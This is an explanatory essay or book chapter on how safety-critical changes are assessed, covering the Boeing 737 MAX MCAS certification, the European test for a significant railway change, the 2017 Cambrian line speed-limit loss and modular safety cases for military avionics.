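The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. It worked less well when changes added up or interacted with older equipment. The rule covers only what a change affects, even if other things might affect the change. The MAX kept the angle-of-attack sensors of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. These measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new software depended on the sensors but did not alter them, so the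 rule did not cover them. They had taken on a new safety role without changing, like the river thermometer in the pump example.

The rule was meant to make manufacturers assume that a change affected the whole aircraft until they showed otherwise. Boeing instead presented each change separately, with evidence that the change met each regulation.

### Classifying failures by their consequences

In a system safety assessment, engineers classify each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The main classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Failures in more severe classes must be less likely. Under FAA guidance, no single fault should cause a catastrophic failure.

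The new software was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor and allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000. It classed an unwanted activation as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Because Boeing put the chance of the aircraft flying in the relevant conditions at 1 in 1,000, MCAS itself could malfunction with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 and still meet that limit.

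The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. The objection matters because a faulty sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight, as happened in both accidents.

The lower classification also allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor and expect the pilots to deal with a fault. If Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it would have needed a way to stop one faulty sensor from causing it.

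### The first version of MCAS

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. In one certification test, in which the pilot gradually tightens a steep turn, the control column became easier to pull, although the regulations required a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem satisfactorily.

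Boeing chose MCAS instead. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. At first it could act only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used a system of the same name on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. But the MAX version lacked the tanker's main safeguards. According to the House Transportation Committee, the tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. The MAX version used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and pilots needed a separate procedure to disable it.

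There was also a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a small change. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In 2013 a group of its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. They warned in their record of the meeting that emphasising a new function might cause "greater certification and training impact". The engineers were classifying their own change, as at UK nuclear sites, but Boeing's classification could affect the sales of a whole aircraft programme.

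### The redesign of March 2016

Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 senior managers on Boeing's MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further.

About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it when he sent the request.

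That June, nine months before certification, a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A meeting on 22 June discussed false readings and concluded that no redesign was needed because other systems would also react to the fault. The engineers had raised the right question, but they relied on a wrong answer about the software and took too favourable a view of the other warnings.

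### Which documents Boeing updated

The requirements for the MCAS software went through several lettered revisions. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and its members saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later versions.

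The inspector general's account differs from the first account, in which Boeing did no documented analysis of the stronger version of MCAS. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing revised its hazard assessment after the 2016 redesign and concluded that an unwanted activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing did not submit this assessment to the FAA.

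Documents quoted by the House Transportation Committee help explain the difference. Boeing recorded hazards on internal "coordination sheets", separate from the formal safety assessment. The sheet dated 30 March 2016 contains the new 2.5-degree limit and the ten-second warning. A sheet from July 2015, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees, contains the same warning, which came from a 2012 simulator session. At least part of the 2016 hazard assessment therefore repeated an old result. Boeing may also have done new analysis, but the simplest explanation is that it revised its internal record and left the formal assessment unchanged.

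| Document | What happened around the redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS software requirements | Boeing revised them to include low speeds |
| Internal hazard assessment | Boeing revised it but did not send it to the FAA |
| System safety assessment | Boeing did not update it to cover the new version |
| Certification plans, which set out how Boeing would meet the regulations | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
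| Analysis of combined failures | Boeing kept it as an internal document |
| Flight crew manual | Boeing removed MCAS with the FAA's permission |

Boeing submitted new revisions of two relevant safety assessments, for the stabiliser in November 2016 and for the automatic flight controls in January 2017. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, neither took account of the redesign. As with the recent date on the Nimrod's safety case, the new revision letters were not evidence that the contents matched the aircraft.

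Boeing did not revise the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high-speed flight the critical case. This reasoning makes some sense for a single activation, because each degree of stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed. But a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and an aircraft with its nose forced down would pick up speed.

Boeing reasoned similarly about the sensors. Its analysis of combined failures covered the loss of one sensor together with a false reading from the other. Because that combination was catastrophic, Boeing did not analyse a false reading from one sensor alone. The single fault appeared less severe but was much more likely, and it was the one that occurred.

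### Who at the FAA knew

FAA test pilots knew that MCAS now worked at low speed because they flew the aircraft in the last months before certification. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment told the inspector general that he did not know about MCAS's increased authority when he recommended delegating the assessment's approval to Boeing. FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know either, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

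A test pilot can judge how an aircraft handles when its systems work, but may have no reason to ask whether an engineer elsewhere has recalculated the effects of a failure. The engineer depends on the documents, and those for the MAX were hard to use because many were revisions of documents for the previous 737 and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them.

The FAA also had fewer chances to notice the gap as certification went on. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, and most other aviation authorities have similar arrangements. In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and it eventually delegated them all. The FAA office that supervised this work had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners, while Boeing's certification organisation had about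 1,500 people.

The FAA accepted the stabiliser assessment in December 2016 and left its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it returned the automatic flight control assessment for corrections, but delegated the final approval at the same time. In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA did its own detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its certification engineers said this gave them their first full picture of how the system worked.

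### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and respond within four seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

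MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it could move it just over one degree in four seconds. Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that much movement. The table applies the same rate to both versions of MCAS, which had limits of 0.6 and 2.5 degrees.

| | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement if the pilot reacts after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
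| Movement if the pilot reacts after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Movement after two full activations with no correction | 1.2 degrees | 5.0 degrees |

The first version of MCAS reached its limit before either a slow or a fast pilot would have reacted, so both would have had the same amount of movement to correct. With the second version, a slow pilot would have had more than twice as much to correct as a fast one. The redesign therefore made the safety argument depend much more heavily on the four-second assumption, although nobody had changed that assumption.

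These figures leave out how long the nose stays down, which also matters. In the 2012 simulator session, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic because the aircraft went too fast to recover. Another responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. An engineer then asked whether they should class the failure as catastrophic, since some airline pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. So the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond was already doubtful for the first version.

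Boeing also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots also had to deal with false airspeed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shook the control column, all caused by the same faulty sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted by the House Transportation Committee, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS amid all these warnings. It compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS had activated but the crew landed safely. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights. The earlier flight shows that the assumption could be wrong even when the crew coped.

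The assumption was also weak because Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience of the previous 737, and some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737. The first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had gone directly to the MAX.

### Boeing's account and the question of compliance

Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed. It pointed out that FAA staff had observed the new version during flight tests. Boeing denied hiding MCAS and said its employees had repeatedly told regulators and airlines about the system and had explicitly described it as new.

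Boeing said its engineers and pilots had discussed a faulty sensor and repeated activations, and had concluded that a crew could handle them with familiar techniques. No specific rule required Boeing to report the ten-second simulator result, so it did not.

The committee accepted that Boeing had told regulators MCAS existed, but concluded that the company had played it down. The evidence supports Boeing's claim that some FAA staff knew about the extension. But telling test pilots did not remove the need to update the documents that other FAA staff used. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that the certification plans would have to be updated after such a change. He also said that when he approved the redesign, he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

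Several reviewers nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no breaches of the rules. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021 but found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs.

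Politicians drew different lessons from this. Two senior Republicans on the committee stressed in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions needed re-evaluation. The committee's Democratic staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. These positions overlap, because if Boeing did comply, the rules allowed a manufacturer to make a system much stronger without updating its safety assessment.

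### Changes in law and practice

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists four design changes the agency required before the MAX could return to service in the US. They included new flight control software to prevent unwanted MCAS activations. The redesigned MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directed the FAA to require a system safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design, and an update whenever a later change is also significant. The assessments must consider effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must give the FAA the data and assumptions used in the assessments.

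The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of systems, such as MCAS, that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. This supports the duty to update assessments, because the FAA cannot decide whether a change is significant unless it knows about the change. The inspector general's 2021 report, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, found that the FAA had relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the report's recommendations.

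A later FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), requires aircraft manufacturers, among others, to have a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had suggested this as one way to give safety specialists more independence, because each of Boeing's system teams both designed its system and assessed its safety. A formal system will help only if those specialists hear about late design changes and have the authority to challenge them.

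In August 2024 the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also standardised the agency's criteria for safety assessments of airliner systems, including flight controls. The rule took effect on 26 September and addressed four long-standing NTSB recommendations, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024). NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.671-1* (2024) records that an advisory group had proposed similar changes by 2001, and that European regulators adopted the group's changes to the main system safety rule in October 2003.

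Common criteria should make assessments easier to compare and check, but they would not by themselves have made Boeing repeat its assessment in March 2016. The Act's requirement to update assessments addresses that failure more directly.

The 2024 criteria will also take many years to reach most of the fleet. They apply to new applications, and under the changed product rule a modified airliner can keep older approvals for parts the change does not affect. In 2025 and 2026, most airliners in service therefore still relied on assessments made under the earlier rules.

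## Changes to railway signalling and the Cambrian line failure

European railway companies decide for themselves whether a change is significant, much as the FAA relied on aircraft manufacturers to identify significant changes. If a company decides that it is, an independent assessor must examine how the company has managed the risks. Regulators and assessors estimate that companies judge only 2% to 5% of changes significant. Independent assessment can also fail, as it did with new signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales, where the assessor accepted a safety argument borrowed from an unfinished French project. In 2017 the signalling let trains run without their temporary speed limits.

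### The European test for a significant change

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. A company proposing a change first asks whether it affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant. The examples in the table are invented.

| Criterion | What the company considers | A change that might count as significant |
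|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The worst credible result if the changed system fails, allowing for safeguards outside it | A fault in new software could send two trains onto the same track |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the company | A company buys signalling that only foreign railways have used |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | New software has to work with equipment from four suppliers |
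| Monitoring | Whether the company would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and step in | A sealed trackside unit gives no sign when it fails |
| Reversibility | Whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system | Crews remove the old signals before the new ones enter service |
| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes to the same system that the company judged not significant | A company makes its third small change to one level crossing |

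For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards, show that it has controlled them and appoint an independent assessment body to check the work. For any other change, it need only keep "adequate documentation" to justify its decision. The engineer's first classification largely determines how much checking follows, as it does at UK nuclear sites.

Additionality deals with small changes that add up, like the four in the pump example that each warmed the water by 2 °C. Suppose a railway raises the speed limit at a footpath crossing, later puts up a cabinet that hides part of the view, and then moves the gates further from the track. Each change alone may leave people enough time to cross safely, but the three together may not. Additionality requires whoever assesses the third change to count the first two as well, whereas small increases in risk can accumulate under the US nuclear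 rule, 10 CFR 50.59.

The engineer can account for the earlier changes only if somebody recorded them and their effect on the margin. But the company judged these changes not significant, so the regulation required the least paperwork for them.

### How companies apply the test

The European Union Agency for Railways asked 115 national safety authorities, certification bodies and assessment bodies how the regulation was working, and 38 replied. According to the replies, summarised in *Report on the return of Experience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), companies relied most on failure consequence, followed by complexity and reversibility. They relied least on additionality, which only a few companies seemed to use.

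Respondents said that companies classed almost all changes as not significant so that they could avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor. Some companies also feared exposing internal problems to an outsider. The companies' written justifications were usually very poor or missing, and many companies treated the duty to keep adequate documentation as "permission to do nothing". An engineer who wanted to apply additionality at such a company would have little documentation to work from.

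The figure of 2% to 5% is weaker evidence than these descriptions. Assessment bodies do not examine changes that companies class as not significant, and the safety authorities that replied had no clear information about how companies justified those decisions. Most respondents were therefore estimating the share without being able to see all the changes. At least 24 of the 38 were assessment bodies, which also have a commercial interest in more changes counting as significant. A low share could be appropriate, since most changes to a railway may well be minor.

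The inconsistency between decisions is harder to explain. Different people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change. A few long-established railway companies classed almost every safety-related change as significant, and gave the rest a lighter risk assessment that an independent person also checked. Railways differ, but probably not by enough to justify both this practice and classing 2% to 5% of changes as significant.

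Declaring a change significant did not ensure a useful assessment either. Companies often appointed the assessor after they had settled the design, when it was too late to change anything important. Some wrote the risk assessment at the end of the project and backdated it. Like the military's "apologetic" safety cases, such assessments could only justify a design the company had already chosen.

The agency found no need to revise the regulation urgently. It blamed inexperience and a shortage of experts, and recommended training. Training should help companies that misunderstand the test, but it gives those avoiding assessors no reason to stop. Some respondents proposed the more direct remedy of having an assessor check the decision on significance itself.

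That decision can also go out of date. SaRS (2021), a British society for safety and reliability engineers, advised that a company can decide from a preliminary description of the change but may need to revise its decision as the design develops. Boeing's MCAS software, for example, became much more powerful after engineers first assessed it.

According to the Czech Rail Authority, an application to authorise a vehicle must now always include an independent assessment, and the European agency is phasing out the option of classing a vehicle change as insignificant. This removes the incentive to misclassify vehicle changes, but the incentive remains for changes to track or signalling.

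### The Cambrian line on 20 October 2017

In March 2011 Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, fully commissioned new signalling on the Cambrian lines as a pilot of the European Rail Traffic Management System. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the signalling works. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. These appear on a screen in the cab, and there are no signals beside the track.

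Signallers at Machynlleth enter temporary speed limits into a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven such limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train. Some had been in place since 2014, although industry standards normally allow six months.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do when it could not resolve a situation. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary limits from the centre's memory, and GEST was supposed to send them again. That night GEST did not, but the signallers' screen showed all seven limits as loaded, so the signallers let the trains run.

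The drivers of the first three trains on the line the next morning reported nothing wrong. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen. There was no accident, but people at a crossing who would have 40 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h would have only 15 seconds at 80 km/h.

### One fault behind both the upload and the check

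GEST's software ran as several parallel parts, called threads. The Operation thread sent the speed limits to the radio block centre, processed the centre's replies and passed them on for the signallers' screen. When this thread stopped, the limits were not sent and the screen kept showing information from before the restart. Two other threads tested the communication links every half second and found them working, but nothing monitored the Operation thread.

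The probable cause was a corrupted database. GEST stored each speed limit in two formats under the same label, and in laboratory tests the thread stopped when it could not find a matching pair. An error message then appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room. Nobody normally worked in that room at Machynlleth, and the signallers' training did not cover the message.

The same fault also defeated the check that should have caught it, in which signallers compared the screen with a printed list after every restart. European requirements set the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, for managing train speeds, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. GEST met only SIL 2, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

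Checking the screen against the list was useful only if the screen was independent of the upload, just as a reactor's protection system relies on its channels failing independently. On the Cambrian line, both depended on the same software thread. The signallers on duty that night could have done the check correctly and still noticed nothing wrong, because the screen matched the list.

### A safety argument borrowed from France

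The European signalling standard EN 50129 provides for several kinds of safety case. A generic product safety case shows that a reusable product meets its safety target under stated conditions. Others cover either a type of application, such as a complete signalling system, or one particular installation. GEST had no product safety case. Ansaldo was developing a similar version of GEST for a French high-speed line and said that its client, the state railway SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case.

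Ansaldo based its safety argument for the Cambrian system on the French one. In its safety report, Ansaldo said that the French version met its safety requirements and that the modifications for Wales preserved this level of safety. It didn't mention that the French design was unfinished. Network Rail countersigned the report.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It asked for one. Ansaldo sent SNCF's comments on a safety analysis of the whole French signalling system. Five of the comments concerned GEST, and Ansaldo had answered them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the observation before the French system entered service.

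On the French line, track maintenance staff entered the temporary limits from a different building from the signallers, so they would have had to check the limits at the signallers' request after every restart. To avoid this awkward procedure, the project then moved the limits into memory that kept its contents during a restart. The change also happened to remove the danger that later appeared in Wales.

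Network Rail and the assessor did not know about the French change. Ansaldo worked on both projects, but thought the Welsh system did not need the new memory because the signallers would check the screen. The Cambrian argument therefore relied on a comparison with a design that no longer existed, even though nobody had altered the equipment in Wales. A rule that applies only when a company changes its own system would not have covered this. If somebody had told Network Rail about the French change, it could have asked why its own system still depended on a human check.

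RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. That may be right, but it depends largely on how rigorous the safety case would have been. Ansaldo's hazard analysis had already missed the weakness, and the same engineers might have missed it again when preparing a safety case.

### Whether the safety case covered the hazard

Ansaldo's hazard log already listed a failure to apply or display the correct limits, just as the fire risk on the Nimrod had already been listed. The log also contained a requirement that the data on the screen always match the data in the radio block centre.

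But the requirement did not specify how the system should achieve this. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and colleagues in Spain developed the software from it. Neither the specification nor the broader system requirements stated that data for the screen must travel by a different path from the upload. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know that the safety argument depended on this separation.

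The later checks did not make up for the omission. The validation test for the requirement specified no way to show that it had been met, or that signallers would be warned if the software failed. Ansaldo could not produce any documented analysis of whether one failed thread could make the screen wrong. A reader of the hazard log could have traced the hazard to a requirement and then to a numbered test, and concluded that someone had dealt with it. Such links help with change impact analysis, but they are little help in judging the quality of the evidence they lead to.

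Network Rail's reviewers also missed the problem. As the client, Network Rail was responsible for reviewing the requirements, but the system was new to Britain and RAIB thought the company probably lacked the experience to do this rigorously. It had hired experienced contractors and set up expert review groups, but neither those groups nor the assessor had instructions to examine the GEST specifications critically. Several groups of experts could therefore review the project without anyone taking responsibility for those specifications.

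### Which records survived

Investigators found only limited information from GEST's original design work. Hitachi's engineers had to reverse engineer the software, which RAIB described as time-consuming. They also built a replica of the Machynlleth system in a laboratory in France, where they reproduced the failure by stopping the Operation thread.

The safety and approval documents had survived better. RAIB could examine the requirements, hazard log, validation report, safety report and correspondence about the assessor's observation. These showed what the companies had approved, but not always why the engineers had designed the software as they did. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis had missed the shared thread. An engineer modifying GEST would have faced the same difficulty, because she could not have judged which features were essential to safety without knowing the reasons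 for them.

Staff also lost evidence while restoring the service. A Network Rail technician and an Ansaldo support engineer cleared the database, and the system overwrote its event logs. The two had no instructions on what to save and had never needed those files before. As a result, RAIB could not confirm that a corrupted database caused the failure, although no other explanation fitted the evidence.

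### Repairing and re-approving the software

RAIB made five recommendations. Oliver Stewart of the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail safety regulator, reported on them in a 2020 letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, and in later letters with the same title.

| Recommendation | Result | Date of ORR's letter accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Network Rail should define its role as a client for safety-critical software | New industry standard, RIS-0745-CCS | March 2023 |
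| Hitachi should review how it designs, checks and keeps records of such software | ORR marked it as implemented | December 2020 |
| Network Rail should improve how it learns from software failures | Online library of case studies, mainly from other industries | March 2024 |
| Both companies should save data after a failure | Written instructions for extracting data before a restart | May 2021 |
| Hitachi should make sure the correct speed limits are present after a restart | Memory that keeps the limits | March 2024 |

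The new standard applies to the whole rail industry and covers assurance throughout a system's life. Stewart (2023) noted that it mostly collects practices that companies should already have been following. The standard may help a client that does not know what to ask its supplier, but Network Rail already had duties under the older standards when it approved GEST.

ORR also asked other railways what they could learn from the failure. HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel, used a train control system from the same supplier. Its engineers made an inexpensive check of whether the failure cast doubt on their own safety argument. They traced what would happen to temporary speed limits after a restart and found that the limits would survive, because HS1 stored them in a different part of the signalling.

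Repairing the Cambrian system took much longer than analysing the failure. Immediately after the incident, staff had to respond to each restart by entering every speed limit by hand and running a test train. Network Rail later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data, and technicians checked every day that trains were receiving the limits. A software update in March 2019, 17 months after the incident, removed the cause of the type of restart that had led to the failure. A year later, Network Rail reported that the system had not restarted itself since the update.

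These measures made a repeat less likely, but safety still depended on people following procedures. Hitachi agreed to install a version of GEST like the French one, and Network Rail expected it in summer 2020. By December 2020 Hitachi had validated a prototype in its factory and was waiting for Network Rail's approval. According to Stewart (2024), the new version came into use in May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident.

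At least 16 months therefore passed between factory validation and use. That period presumably also included installation and Network Rail's own tests, so it does not show how long approval itself took. The pandemic had also delayed related work on the line. The length of the wait is still notable because the supplier already had a working design in France and everyone agreed that the change would make the railway safer.

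The letters, which do not give the cost of the repair, suggest that railways combine software changes to save time and money. Network Rail told ORR that adding a data logger as a separate project would be "lengthy and costly" (Stewart, 2021). It asked Hitachi to look into adding one as part of a larger upgrade already planned for new trains. Grouping changes spreads the cost, but a useful safety improvement may have to wait for the rest of the package.

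Network Rail tested the repaired system and showed that the 2017 failure could not recur. The wider claim that the software was safe rested mainly on compliance with development standards, because ordinary testing cannot guarantee that software has no faults. The same family of standards had governed the original software. The new argument is stronger mainly because the design is simpler. The radio block centre now keeps temporary speed limits through a restart, so safety no longer depends on a signaller noticing a failed upload.

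## Modular safety cases in military avionics

Network Rail combined software changes partly because handling each one separately took time and money. In the 2000s a group of aerospace companies tried to reduce the cost of changes to military aircraft by splitting the safety case into modules, so that a small change would need only a small update. Their trial showed that engineers could write such a safety case for a real aircraft's computer, but not that later changes became cheaper. Industry has been slow to take up the method.

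The companies belonged to the Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium formed in 1979. In 2007 its members were BAE Systems, AgustaWestland, General Dynamics UK, GE Aviation and Selex, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) paid for the work. Much of the theory came from Tim Kelly, who had earlier worked with McDermid on tracing a change through a safety argument. His *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) set out how to divide an argument into modules.

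### Why small changes cost so much

Analysis by IAWG's members suggested that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of re-approving an aircraft system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original approval. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports this finding without giving the figures.

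According to Kelly, engineers may believe that a change leaves most parts of a safety case unaffected but struggle to justify not re-examining them. If the case is one long argument, nothing in it marks where the effects of a change should stop.

Integrated modular avionics was making the problem more pressing. In these systems, several pieces of software share the same processors, which makes it easier to add or move software without fitting another computer. But if the safety case covers only one arrangement of the software, every new arrangement needs a new case. Kelly thought justifying every possible arrangement in advance would be far too expensive for all but the smallest systems.

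### How the method works

Engineers first list the changes the system may need during its life. In IAWG's trial, these included new requirements from the MOD, aircrew or regulators, repairs to known faults, and replacements for obsolete hardware. The engineers also considered side effects, such as losing the software tools they needed to maintain the system. Since the full list would be unmanageable, they shorten it based on each change's likelihood, frequency, size, complexity and importance to safety.

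They then divide the safety argument into modules so that each likely change should affect only one. If they expect to replace the navigation software every few years but leave the fuel software alone, the arguments for the two should be in separate modules. Boundaries that suit one change may not suit another, and IAWG found that many of its scenarios required a compromise.

For each module, the engineers write down what the component guarantees and what it depends on. A guarantee holds only if all its dependencies are met. A component's module often contains no claim about safety. It might state that a fuel gauge is accurate to within 5%, while the argument about whether a larger error would endanger the aircraft is made elsewhere. The engineers have a safety argument for the whole system only once they have joined the modules together.

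Engineers join the modules of a safety case with written contracts, each of which records how one component's guarantee satisfies another's dependency. If one module referred directly to a claim in another, engineers would have to edit the first module whenever that claim changed. With a contract in between, they can edit the contract instead.

A contract must also state any conditions on the guarantee. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give an example in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*. A computer prevents programs from communicating except by approved routes, but only if they run in two particular partitions, which are protected sections of the computer. If the contract left this out, an engineer might move a program to a third partition and assume that the protection still applied. IAWG first tried recording contracts in tables, but the tables had no room for the reasoning that connected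 one claim to another, so it switched to diagrams.

When a component changes, the engineers check whether its guarantees and dependencies still hold. If they do, the other modules can stay as they are. Kelly illustrated this with a safety case of 14 modules. Modifying one program would require an update to only one module. Adding a program would require a new module and updates to two others. New hardware would affect more of the argument, including the modules on the hardware and on communication between programs. He worked this out on paper, assuming that the interfaces between modules stay the same.

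### Replacing one component

Suppose an aircraft's computer repeats its work every 100 milliseconds. In each cycle, the navigation software may use 30 milliseconds of processor time, the fuel software 25 and the display software 35, which leaves 10 spare. The fuel software uses the aircraft's position to warn the crew when they must turn back.

The navigation module in the safety case might contain the following:

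- Guarantee: the software supplies a position accurate to 100 metres in every cycle.
- Dependencies: the satellite receiver works, and the software gets the 30 milliseconds it needs in every cycle.

One contract links the guarantee of position accuracy to the fuel software, which needs a position accurate to 200 metres. Another links the need for processor time to the operating system, which guarantees 30 milliseconds.

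The manufacturer then replaces the navigation software. The new program is accurate to 80 metres and never takes more than 28 milliseconds. An engineer puts the new test results in the navigation module and confirms that both contracts still hold. She does not need to reopen the argument about fuel warnings, because the fuel software still receives everything it relies on.

Now suppose that the new program is just as accurate but sometimes needs 45 milliseconds. The three programs together could need 105 milliseconds in a 100-millisecond cycle, and the contract on processor time no longer holds. If the operating system lets the navigation software overrun, the fuel software may run late and delay its warning, even though nobody has changed it. If the operating system stops the navigation software after 30 milliseconds, the other programs still get their allotted time, but the fuel software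 may not receive a position.

The engineers could make the new program faster. They could also give it the spare 10 milliseconds and take five more from the display, but then they would have to re-examine the display and operating system modules as well. They can use the contract to find what needs re-examining, but it cannot keep that work small when the change uses up a resource that other components share.

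### The trials

IAWG tested the method on the mission computer of an aircraft that the MOD was buying from BAE Systems. The team wrote a modular safety case for the software while the project wrote a conventional one, so the aircraft's approval did not depend on an experiment. IAWG's internal report numbers include the letters AJT, a common abbreviation for "advanced jet trainer", so the aircraft was probably the Hawk trainer.

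The Hawk's mission computer would have been a demanding test. According to Rapita Systems' *BAE Systems Hawk Case Study*, it runs hundreds of thousands of lines of code in 25 partitions on one processor. BAE hired Rapita, which sells software analysis tools, to find ways to reduce the worst-case running time, and Rapita reports a 23% reduction in the partitions it analysed. BAE's interest in the reduction suggests that processor time was scarce. If so, contracts like the one in the navigation example would have been easy to break.

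Fenn and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the modular approach was feasible for this kind of computer. The trial covered only the software, and the team took the guarantees and dependencies from an existing design. The trial therefore could not show whether planning the design and the safety case together would have produced better boundaries. IAWG was still developing its process for handling later changes, so the trial tested how to write a modular safety case but not how to update one, which is where the savings were expected to come from.

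IAWG reported no measured savings. It aimed to bring the cost in line with the size of the change, and its account of existing costs came from its members' own analysis. The same software had two safety cases, so the effort of writing them could have been compared, but Fenn and colleagues give no hours for either.

IAWG also developed a way to judge whether a system suited the method, and tried it on a helicopter. The assessment covered whether the owner expected changes that could be confined to individual modules, whether parts of the system would be reused, whether the design was modular, whether suppliers would cooperate, and whether the system was large enough to justify the effort.

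After further trials, IAWG published an eight-step process that covered updates as well as the original safety case. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, found that its guidance gave little detail on how to analyse the impact of a change. The accompanying example showed the results of that analysis but not how the engineers had reached them.

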